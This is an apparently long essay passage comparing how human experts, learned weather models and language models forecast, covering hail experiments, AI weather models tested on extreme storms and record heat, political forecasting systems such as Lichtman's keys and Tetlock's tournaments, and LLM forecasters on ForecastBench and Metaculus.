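Most people seem not to add up all the cues. According to *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, Gluck, Shohamy and Myers found that about 80 to 90 per cent of their participants began by learning only what each card meant when it appeared alone, and guessed when they saw several. Other researchers later objected that some of these participants may have had no strategy at all. In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) avoided part of this problem by checking how 22 young adults responded to each combination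 of cues, using cartoon sea animals instead of tarot cards. Most relied mainly on the two strong cues and less on the weak ones. When both strong cues appeared and pointed in opposite directions, a weak cue should have decided the answer, but it made no difference to people's choices. This is closer to take-the-best than to adding up all the cues.

The learning is also at least partly conscious. Kemény (2014), in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, notes that healthy adults can report some of what they learned and say they used memories and rules. Price, in *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes to performance*, found that disrupting conscious learning affected accuracy, while disrupting unconscious learning did not.

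When people face unfamiliar cues and have no explanation for them, they tend to use a few and neglect the rest. That supports the view that people reason by rules of thumb, but the task leaves them little alternative. Only the experimenter's table of odds connects a tarot card to rain, so knowing about moisture and rising air doesn't help. To find out whether forecasters use such knowledge, researchers need to test them on real weather.

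### Seven meteorologists and 75 radar scans

Thomas Stewart and colleagues did this in 1989, in an experiment on hail that Hammond and Lusk (1991), in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, reprint in full. The data came from the summer of 1985, when a Doppler radar scanned storms while teams of observers chased them to see which produced hail. Stewart and colleagues selected 75 scans and reduced each to six cues:

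- how strongly the storm's core reflected the radar at low level
- how strongly it did so at middle level, 6.4 kilometres above the ground
- whether the echo strengthened sharply near one side of the storm
- whether the storm tilted
- how fast the air within it rotated or converged
- whether a further radar measurement, called differential reflectivity, showed a pattern typical of hail

Seven research meteorologists looked at the cues and estimated the probability of hail within the next 30 minutes. They separately estimated the probability of severe hail, with stones at least three quarters of an inch across. They also judged 25 of the scans a second time, and none reported noticing the repetition.

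Stewart and colleagues then tried to reproduce each person's forecasts with an additive model, meaning a weighted sum of the cues:

F = c + b₁L + b₂L² + b₃M + b₄M² + b₅G + b₆T + b₇R + b₈R² + b₉D + e

F is the forecast, L and M are the low-level and middle-level reflectivity, and R is the rotation. G, T and D stand for the sharp echo, the tilt and the hail pattern, and each equals 1 if the scan shows that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The formula includes the squares of L, M and R because most of the meteorologists raised their forecasts faster as these cues got stronger. The last term, e, is the part of the forecast that the other terms don't reproduce. For each meteorologist, least-squares regression found the constant c and the nine weights that made the sum of e² as small as possible.

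The formula is additive because no term multiplies one cue by another. A given amount of rotation therefore raises the forecast by the same number of points whether the reflectivity is strong or weak. The meteorologists all reported that the meaning of one cue depended on the others, yet the formulas accounted for 80 to 92 per cent of the variance in their forecasts. Since the meteorologists didn't always give the same answer when they saw a scan twice, that was nearly all the variation a formula could capture.

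The weights differed from person to person. One meteorologist gave middle-level reflectivity almost half of the total weight when forecasting hail of any size, while another gave it 14 per cent and relied most on rotation. The meteorologists' forecasts agreed better than these differences would suggest, with a typical correlation of 0.86, because the cues tend to rise and fall together and people who favour different cues therefore usually reach similar answers. Stewart and colleagues call this "false agreement" and expected it to break down in the difficult cases where the cues conflict.

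None of the meteorologists forecast hail very well. Stewart and colleagues found that most of them would have had smaller errors if they had given every storm the same probability, equal to the share of storms in the sample that produced hail. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows that share in advance. The meteorologists could still distinguish the dangerous storms to some extent, and for six of the seven, the formula derived from the person's forecasts captured most of that ability. The exception was the most accurate meteorologist, whose forecasts of any hail had a correlation of 0.48 with what happened, against 0.41 for the formula. The difference might reflect a skill that the formula missed, or luck, because hail followed only 11 of the 75 scans and severe hail only four.

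### Why the formula beat 250 rules

The experiment compared the additive formula with HAIL, an expert system that two of Stewart's colleagues had already built. An expert system is a program of hand-written rules meant to imitate a specialist, and HAIL's 250 rules came from long discussions with one meteorologist about how he judged storms. Unlike the formula, HAIL allowed the cues to interact. But the formula reproduced every meteorologist's forecasts better than HAIL did, including those of the man who had developed the rules.

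This is weak evidence that experts who believe they have an elaborate system really have a handful of weights, because the comparison was uneven. Stewart and colleagues fitted a new formula to each person's forecasts but used the same version of HAIL for everybody. HAIL also sorted storms into only five categories, from harmless to severe. They turned these into probabilities by looking up how often hail had followed each category in a larger set of scans. The frequencies were 4, 23, 35, 35 and 33 per cent. HAIL's three highest categories therefore gave almost the same probability of hail of any size, and could not match the forecasts of a person who gave some of those storms a far higher probability than others.

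The formula imitated people better than HAIL did, but it was no better at predicting hail. HAIL's forecasts of severe hail had a correlation of 0.41 with the outcome, which put it near the best of the meteorologists.

### A good additive fit does not show that the mind adds

An additive formula can imitate a forecaster who never adds up evidence. Suppose a forecaster looks for two signs of hail and gives a probability of 60 per cent if both are present and zero otherwise. Suppose also that in 100 storms, 40 show both signs, 40 show neither, and 20 show only one, 10 for each sign. The best additive formula starts at −6 per cent and adds 30 percentage points for each sign present.

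| Signs present | Number of storms | Forecaster's probability | Formula's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0% | −6% |
| One | 20 | 0% | 24% |
| Both | 40 | 60% | 54% |

The formula accounts for 83 per cent of the variance in the forecasts, which is within the range that Stewart and colleagues found. But it misdescribes the forecaster's reasoning, and it gives a seriously wrong number for storms with only one sign. It does well overall because those storms are uncommon. If the two signs were unrelated, half of the storms would show just one of them, and the formula would account for only 67 per cent of the variance.

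The numbers are invented, but the correlation of 0.6 between the signs is realistic, because it matches that between the two reflectivity cues in the hail experiment. So the seven meteorologists might have been right that they combined the cues in a complicated way. The experiment can't show whether they did, because the cues conflicted in too few of its storms to reveal the difference.

A larger problem, which even a perfect test of addition would not solve, is that the meteorologists had only six numbers to work from. They complained that they couldn't forecast properly without knowing how the storm had developed, what the surrounding conditions were like, and where the storm was in relation to the radar. Someone who predicts a storm by imagining how it will develop needs this information. A single scan can look the same whether the storm is growing or dying, just as a photograph of a ball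 in mid-air doesn't show which way it is moving. Stewart and colleagues replied that they could offer only what the available data contained, and warned against assuming that forecasters behave the same way at work as they did in the study.

The experiment shows that experts given only a list of cues produce forecasts that look like a weighted sum of those cues. It doesn't show how they forecast when they have the means to use a better method.

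### What working forecasters describe

Psychologists who study forecasters at work give a different picture. Rebecca Pliske and colleagues in 2004, and Robert Hoffman and colleagues in their 2017 book *Minding the Weather*, describe experienced forecasters as using dynamic mental models, in which they picture the atmosphere and follow its changes. Hoffman and colleagues drew on studies that used the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult case, and on concept mapping, in which experts lay out how the ideas in their field are connected. According to a review of the book by Patrick McCarthy, a retired Canadian meteorologist, they found that the best forecasters think more abstractly than merely competent ones, and that forecasters who rely on rules of thumb or on computer forecasts stop improving.

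That supports kleinbl00's view, but the same experts also have what McCarthy calls "an extensive mental library of past cases", which is not a world model in Mitchell's sense. A forecaster may recognise that today's map resembles one from a few winters ago and only then think about how the two differ. This fits well with Mitchell's guess that people use a mixture.

However, interviews are weak evidence of how forecasters reach a forecast, because the reasons people give when asked may not be the ones that guided them. In the card experiments, participants' choices did not always match the strategy they said they had used. Hammond and Lusk also found that experts' descriptions of their thinking differed from what the researchers could measure. In one of their studies, meteorologists forecasting thunderstorms near Denver's airport did better on busy, stressful days than on quiet ones. Psychologists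 had predicted more accurately than the forecasters which conditions would help.

Interviews are more convincing about what forecasters know and what information they look for. The hail experiment offers some independent support for this, because the meteorologists asked for the history of each storm when nobody was interviewing them about mental models. McCarthy also describes a Canadian training programme, Project Phoenix, which found that forecasters had become too dependent on computer models and that retraining improved their performance. This is better evidence than an interview because the programme changed how people worked, although McCarthy was one of its founders.

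Moving images would be a fairer test than single scans, and Hammond and Lusk report a study that used them to test forecasts of microbursts, sudden downdraughts that can bring down an aircraft. Forecasters watched storms develop, as they would at work, and judged both the warning signs and the chance of a microburst. They agreed with each other even less than forecasters who had received the warning signs as fixed numbers. Some of them had worked together for years, yet their agreement on the sign they considered most important was close to zero, so if they were running mental models of the storm, those models differed between forecasters.

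One person's forecasts can be quite consistent, as most of the repeated hail scans showed, even though people in the same profession don't share a common system of rules. Weather forecasters at least find out within hours whether they were right, whereas political forecasters often don't.

### Forecasting from physics and forecasting from the past

Most modern forecasts depend on a computer simulation. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each point a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. Equations describe how these quantities affect one another, and a computer uses them to work out the state of the atmosphere a short time later. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the day being forecast. The model approximates anything too small for the grid, such as a single cloud.

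A physics-based weather model is a simulator of the kind at the top of Mitchell's scale. To find out what a drier atmosphere would do, you change the humidity and run it again. Its equations rest on laws of motion and heat that scientists discovered largely by studying things other than weather, so they are also an example of people applying knowledge from elsewhere. But no forecaster solves these equations mentally. Lewis Fry Richardson tried to solve them with pen and paper during the First World War, and the pressure change he calculated was wildly wrong. The success of physics-based forecasting shows what generations of scientists can build, but it doesn't show that any one person has such a model in their head.

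A learned weather model contains none of these equations. Its developers train a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t))

Here x(t) is the whole atmosphere at time t and M is the network. To forecast several days ahead, the network takes its own last output as the next input. Most networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. Once training is over, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

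The learned models contain no physical equations, but they still depend partly on physics-based models. They learn from ERA5, which combines real observations with the output of a physics-based model to fill in the places where nobody took a measurement. Most also start each forecast from conditions that a physics-based system has estimated.

### A hurricane without water

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether such a network had learned the physics by giving four artificial situations to Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5. They started with an average atmosphere for the season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and corrected the network's output at each step so that this atmosphere would stay still if undisturbed. Then they introduced one local disturbance and watched what happened.

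In the hurricane experiment, the disturbance was a small area of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic. It did not grow if the pressure at its centre was less than about 5 hectopascals below its surroundings. Stronger disturbances became hurricanes and took a realistic path to the north-west. Hakim and Masanam then took a storm that had grown quickly and reran it with all the water vapour removed from the starting conditions, and it died away. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water, so this is the right answer to the question about dry air, and it could not have come from the rule "low pressure means rain".

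In a second experiment, Hakim and Masanam changed the pressure pattern several kilometres up but left the wind as it was, a mismatch that the real atmosphere quickly removes. After one hour, air was moving towards the area of low pressure at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning to the right, as moving air does in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. By six hours, it was flowing almost parallel to the lines of equal height, as wind normally does outside the tropics. The other two experiments, on tropical heating and on winter storms in the Pacific, also produced the patterns that textbooks describe.

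In Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather, the effects of local disturbances spread outwards at plausible speeds. The researchers had expected immediate effects all over the world, because nothing in the training prevented them. Separate rules for familiar weather maps would be unlikely to produce the gradual spread. But Hakim and Masanam chose the tests themselves, judged the results by whether they looked right, and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, trained separately to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Its forecasts also jumped when one network took over from another, so the networks were not fully consistent with each other.

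Pangu-Weather had seen plenty of hurricanes during training, too. The starting conditions were new to it, but a hurricane was not.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the outcome is also new. They trained versions of another learned model, FourCastNet, from scratch on five selections of past weather, with five networks for each selection. One selection left out all moments with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which removed about a quarter of the data. Another kept the strong cyclones but removed the same amount of data at random, to make sure that a smaller training set wasn't the problem. They then tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from later years.

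All the networks forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but those trained without strong cyclones could not forecast a Category 5 storm. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure. The lowest tropical pressure in these networks' training data was 988 hectopascals, and their typical forecasts hardly went below 980, while the pressure in the real storms fell below 970. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already strong, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. Nothing built into a physics-based model would cause this, since its equations apply to storms of any strength.

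The training data still included winter storms outside the tropics with very low pressures, but these did not help, apparently because such storms work differently, getting their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the networks could use what they had learned from cyclones in the Atlantic and elsewhere. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks with full training. The rules therefore carried over to some extent to a new place, but not to a new strength or from one kind of storm to another.

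Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts of wind and pressure fitted together. Above the surface layer, air circling a cyclone approximately obeys

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure field, where g is gravity and ∂Z/∂r is how steeply the height Z of a given pressure level rises with distance r from the centre. On the right, V is the wind speed, V²/r is the outward effect of moving in a circle, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. In ERA5 the two sides match. In FourCastNet's forecasts the wind and pressure were inconsistent within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even for networks whose training data included strong cyclones and which forecast their intensity fairly well.

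### Record heat and the newest models

FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones have since been tested on extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month. The 2020 data alone included 162,751 heat records, counting each map square and each time separately. The learned models GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather did well on average weather and mostly beat HRES, the leading European physics-based model, but HRES did better on the records at nearly every forecast range. The learned models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old maximum.

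In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of this came from how the models were compared. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast 35, because that gives the lowest expected error. It will then miss every 40-degree day, even if it has the odds right. HRES runs a single simulation, which may produce either 30 or 40, so it sometimes forecasts the extreme correctly.

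Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that give a range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models, GenCast and FGN, against the European physics-based ensemble for 2022. The ensemble is a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. For record heat three days ahead, the learned models' probability errors were 21 and 24 per cent smaller than the ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned models. A simple statistical correction to the ensemble removed most of this gap, but the learned models still gave better probabilities.

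The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which shared fewer than half of their heat records. The learned models did clearly better on one and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. But the objection about averages may not explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. HRES also did better when they looked only at cases where both it and GraphCast had forecast a record, although there were far fewer of these.

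Predicting a local record is also an easier test than predicting a storm stronger than any in the training data. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, other places had already been as hot, and a network could have learned about such heat from Spain. Sun and colleagues had already found that learning from other places in this way works to some extent. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out difficulties with weather beyond anything in the training data.

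Learned models forecast some aspects of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models and others worse. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not when storms made rare, sudden turns. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the storms of 2025. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN forecast the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based ensemble forecast more accurately.

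Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether wind and pressure were consistent with each other. FGN's training scores each quantity at each place separately, so it does not directly reward this consistency. After allowing for the storms' general weakness, both learned models reproduced the usual relationship between a cyclone's peak wind and its lowest pressure. This test is less demanding than the balance that FourCastNet failed, which has to hold at every distance from the centre, but the result is hard to explain if the network has unrelated rules for wind and pressure.

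As of late 2026, the best learned models forecast ordinary temperatures, many heat records and the paths of cyclones better than the leading physics-based ensemble. They are weaker at forecasting the peak strength of cyclones. It is uncertain whether they could forecast a storm of a strength absent from their training data, and Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that withhold extreme events from training. Such experiments would be hard to run on human forecasters, because all trained meteorologists have at least read about Category 5 hurricanes.

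## Forecasting politics

usualgerman's other good example was predicting a revolution from the pattern of earlier ones. Scholars have turned this idea into explicit rules, for elections as well as upheavals, and some have published their forecasts in advance. That makes the rules easier to test than a private hunch.

### Thirteen keys to the White House

In 1981, the historian Allan Lichtman and the seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok borrowed a method from earthquake research to look for patterns in the American presidential elections of 1860 to 1980. The system that Lichtman developed from this work has 13 statements, which he calls keys. Each is either true or false, and a true one favours the party that holds the White House:

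- The party's position: it has more seats in the House of Representatives than after the previous midterm elections, nobody seriously contests its nomination, its candidate is the sitting president, and there is no significant third party.
- The economy: there is no recession during the campaign, and growth per person over the term has at least matched the average of the previous two terms.
- The government's record: it has made major changes to national policy, has had a major success abroad, and has avoided sustained unrest, major scandal and major failure abroad.
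- The candidates: the party's own is charismatic or a national hero, and the opponent is neither.

If six or more keys are false, the party in power loses. This amounts to tallying the cues, with a threshold added.

Lichtman forecast ten presidential elections between 1984 and 2020, and how many he got right depends on whether he was predicting the popular vote or the presidency. He chose Al Gore in 2000, who won only the popular vote, and Donald Trump in 2016, who won only the presidency. Lichtman counts both as successes, saying that he changed what the keys predict between those elections. If all ten forecasts are judged by the same standard, he was right nine times whichever one is used, though several of those elections weren't close.

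In September 2024, he forecast that Kamala Harris would win. He counted three keys as false: the Democrats had lost House seats in 2022, the sitting president was no longer running, and Harris did not meet his definition of charismatic. He was unsure about the two keys on foreign affairs, but even if both were false, there would be only five false keys. Trump won the presidency and the popular vote.

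The keys did not cover the sharp rise in prices since 2021, one of voters' main complaints, because the economic keys concern recession and growth. The Democrats had also replaced their candidate after the primaries, which no party had done in the elections that Lichtman and Keilis-Borok studied. Thirteen true-or-false statements can combine in 8,192 ways, and the two researchers had 31 elections to learn from. A counting rule gives an answer for every combination, including those that have never occurred, but it cannot take account of new factors that matter.

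Applying the keys also takes judgment. Lichtman considered Barack Obama charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012, without a rule for deciding this. The system's successes may therefore be partly due to its inventor's knowledge of American politics.

### Four variables and a civil war

Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a more rigorous system in 2010. They had worked for a task force, funded by the US government, that wanted warning of civil wars and of the collapse of democracies. They compared countries where such a crisis began between 1955 and 2003 with countries that stayed stable, and found that they needed only four variables:

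- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries were in armed conflict
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

The type of regime mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which rival factions each tried to take everything for themselves. The model distinguished countries heading for a crisis from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

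That sounds close to what usualgerman described, but crises are rare. Suppose that 4 of 160 countries will have one, and that the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag about 3 of the 4, along with about 31 of the 156 that will stay stable, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be false alarms. The list would still help an aid agency decide where to send analysts, but a warning would not be enough to predict a revolution in a particular country.

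The four variables are also of little use for predicting the effects of an intervention. Infant mortality probably predicts instability because it reflects poverty and bad government. A vaccination campaign that halved it would immediately lower the model's estimate of the risk, even though the government was as bad as before. Anyone who understands why the cue works can see this. Goldstone and his colleagues understood it, and had used their knowledge of politics to decide which of many possible variables to try. As with take-the-best, the simple rule came after people had worked out which cues to use.

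### Why revolutions surprise good observers

In the autumn of 1989, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, which astonished most people who studied them. The economist Timur Kuran argued that we should expect such revolutions to surprise us. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions because dissent is dangerous, but dissent becomes less dangerous as more people join in. So each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will protest too.

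A version of Kuran's own example has ten citizens, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first citizen protests alone because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. Suppose a bad encounter with the police lowers one citizen's threshold from 2 to 1. That person joins the first, and two protesters are enough to bring out the other citizen with a threshold of 2. Those three bring out a fourth, and so on until nine of the ten citizens are protesting.

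The day before, a visitor would have seen one dissident and nine apparently loyal citizens, whichever set of thresholds the population had. The citizens couldn't have known much more, because they hide their thresholds from one another too. Kuran cites a survey in which about three quarters of East Germans said their revolution had completely surprised them.

Kuran also explains why revolutions look predictable afterwards. Once a regime has fallen, people who hid their anger can talk about it, and people who were content have a reason to claim they were angry. As a result, history books describe many warning signs. Someone who learns these signs from the books will overestimate how well they predict revolutions, especially if they never read about countries that had the same troubles and no revolution.

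This is a serious objection to usualgerman's example, but it doesn't help kleinbl00 much either. Kuran's theory is a small world model in the demanding sense. You can use it to work out what would happen if the government published honest opinion polls, or if the police became more brutal. But you can't use it to predict when a revolution will happen, because that depends on thresholds nobody can observe. So a person may understand very well how revolutions work and still fail to see one coming.

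### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of how well experts foresee political events. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, both inside and outside their specialities. A typical question had three possible answers. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the answers according to how likely they thought each was.

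Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them will happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the long-run frequency of such events, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't discriminate at all.

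The experts often struggled to beat chance, and they did worse than simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

The experts who forecast better differed from the others in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms for two kinds of thinker. A hedgehog knows one big thing, such as class, markets or ethnic hatred, and explains most events by it. A fox knows many smaller things and combines them differently from case to case. Foxes were more accurate and less overconfident. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-range predictions within their own speciality, where they knew enough to build a convincing story for whatever their theory implied.

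A hedgehog's big idea often works as a heuristic, since it picks out one feature of every situation and ignores the rest. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that world models are bad for forecasting and heuristics are good. The foxes come closer to what kleinbl00 admires, because they bring knowledge from many parts of life to a single question, but they don't organize it into a system. They decide afresh each time which considerations apply, without a rule, so they don't fit usualgerman's view either.

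This looseness also causes errors. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail several ways a country's future might unfold, then judge how likely each was. Their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent, and the foxes' totals were higher than the hedgehogs' because a fox can find something plausible in almost any scenario. Even the foxes forecast less accurately than good statistical models.

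### When experience can be trusted

Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment with Tversky, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled firefighters, spent several years trying to work out why they disagreed so much about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agree that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

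Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. When researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using real signs, a few of which were not yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein put them in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They suggest imagining that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, in which case the twentieth century would have been very different in ways nobody can specify.

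Weather forecasters meet both conditions well when they predict temperature and rain, because the physics is the same every day and they find out the next day whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are less successful with hail, which fits the poor scores of the seven meteorologists in the hail experiment. A daily forecaster gets about 14,600 results in a 40-year career, compared with ten for a specialist in American presidential elections.

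In a dictatorship, the cues can be misleading. If Kuran is right, a large and enthusiastic crowd at a state parade shows mainly that people are afraid to stay away, and an observer who takes it as a sign of support may seem to be right until the regime falls. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience.

The two conditions apply to recognition, in which a person sees a familiar pattern and an answer comes to mind. Someone with a good enough causal model can sometimes do without these conditions, as when an engineer calculates the load on a new kind of bridge. Political forecasters have little chance to recognise patterns and no theory precise enough to replace recognition.

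### What the best forecasters do

In his first study, Tetlock asked about events up to several years away. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a tournament with questions about nearer events, and five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on the winning team's first two years, when 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

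They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is

B = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 75 per cent to something that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

The same people kept doing well. If politics were wholly unpredictable, the people at the top of the ranking would have changed at random. This consistency is hard to reconcile with zero validity, at least for questions resolved within months. Kahneman and Klein claimed zero validity only for long-term forecasts.

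The best forecasters were good at spotting patterns, open to evidence against their own views, and well informed about politics. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Mellers and colleagues illustrate why political knowledge matters with the question of whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A newspaper reader might have learned that most members were in favour and concluded that recognition was near. Somebody who knew how the UN works would also have known that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote.

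The winning team also tested rules of thumb by randomly assigning some participants to a course on reasoning with probabilities, which took less than an hour. It taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, extend persistent trends, average several estimates, use a tested statistical model if there was one, and beware of wishful thinking. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with an untrained group, across four years of tournaments. If an untrained person scored 0.30, a similar person with training would score between about 0.27 and 0.28.

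This is the best evidence in usualgerman's favour from any political study. The course taught general heuristics that made people better at forecasting wars and elections. But participants had to supply the facts themselves and work out what counted as a similar event.

### One forecast, step by step

Suppose that someone asks whether the coalition government of Norland, an invented country, will fall within six months. Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds:

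new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is before a fall ÷ how common it is otherwise)

The forecaster finds records of coalitions like Norland's covering 200 six-month periods, 20 of which ended in a collapse. Then they read that the junior partner is threatening to leave. In the records, partners made such threats in 12 of the 20 periods that ended in a collapse (60 per cent) and in 36 of the other 180 (20 per cent), so a threat triples the odds of a collapse.

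| Step | Odds of a fall | Probability | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the base rate | 1 to 9 | 10% | Records, once someone has decided which coalitions are similar |
| Allow for the threat | 3 to 9 | 25% | Records |
| Allow for Norland's constitution | 1 to 6 | 14% | Knowledge of the world |
| Three months pass and nothing happens | 1 to 12.5 | 7% | A rule for the passage of time |

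The adjustment for the constitution needs the most knowledge of the world. In Norland, parliament can remove a government only by electing another in its place, so the junior partner would have to vote alongside a party it detests. The forecaster also knows that the partner's annual conference is next week, and that party leaders like to sound tough before a conference. They decide this threat is less alarming than most and halve the odds. No table of past cases contains that figure, and another forecaster with the same facts might have cut the odds by a third or left them unchanged.

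The last step assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the six months. If the chance of surviving all six is 86 per cent, the chance of surviving any three is the square root of that, about 93 per cent. This is a good rule unless the forecaster knows that the risk is uneven, for example because the budget vote is in the fifth month.

The forecaster could compare Norland's government with all coalitions, three-party coalitions, or governments in the middle of a banking crisis, and each choice gives a different base rate. Choosing the comparison class well requires some idea of what makes governments fall.

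### Language models against expert forecasters

In the past year, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on many short-range questions. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems against superforecasters, people whom Tetlock's group identified as exceptionally accurate. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are created from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, a lead equal to roughly a year of AI progress, and projected that the gap would close in November 2026.

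The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. It ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

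The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do best in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Its other complaint, which matters more for the dispute about heuristics, is that ForecastBench showed the systems the current market price for each market question. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

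Copying the market price is an excellent rule of thumb that requires no understanding of politics. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none, human or machine, that beat the market price it was given by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament that compares AI systems with a current team of human professionals, whose forecasts are hidden from the AI systems. The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the AI team and the human team gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, so it typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26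 for the latest round, a difference of about 0.3 per cent, which is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that some other claims of parity are based on questions about past events, whose answers a system may have found by accident. That can't explain the Metaculus results, since nobody knew the answers when the forecasts closed. But the Metaculus questions range from elections to car sales, and nearly all have an answer within months, so the results don't show whether AI systems can foresee revolutions.

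Some of the systems' rules of thumb come directly from people. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes the instructions that Metaculus gives to its own AI forecasters. The model must describe what will happen if nothing changes, sketch one scenario for each answer, and remember that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Most of this would be familiar to forecasters from Tetlock's tournaments.

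### Do the probabilities fit together?

Researchers can test whether a forecaster's beliefs form a system by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are compatible. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) describe, for example, a forecaster that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election. They devised ten consistency checks and found that models with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate.

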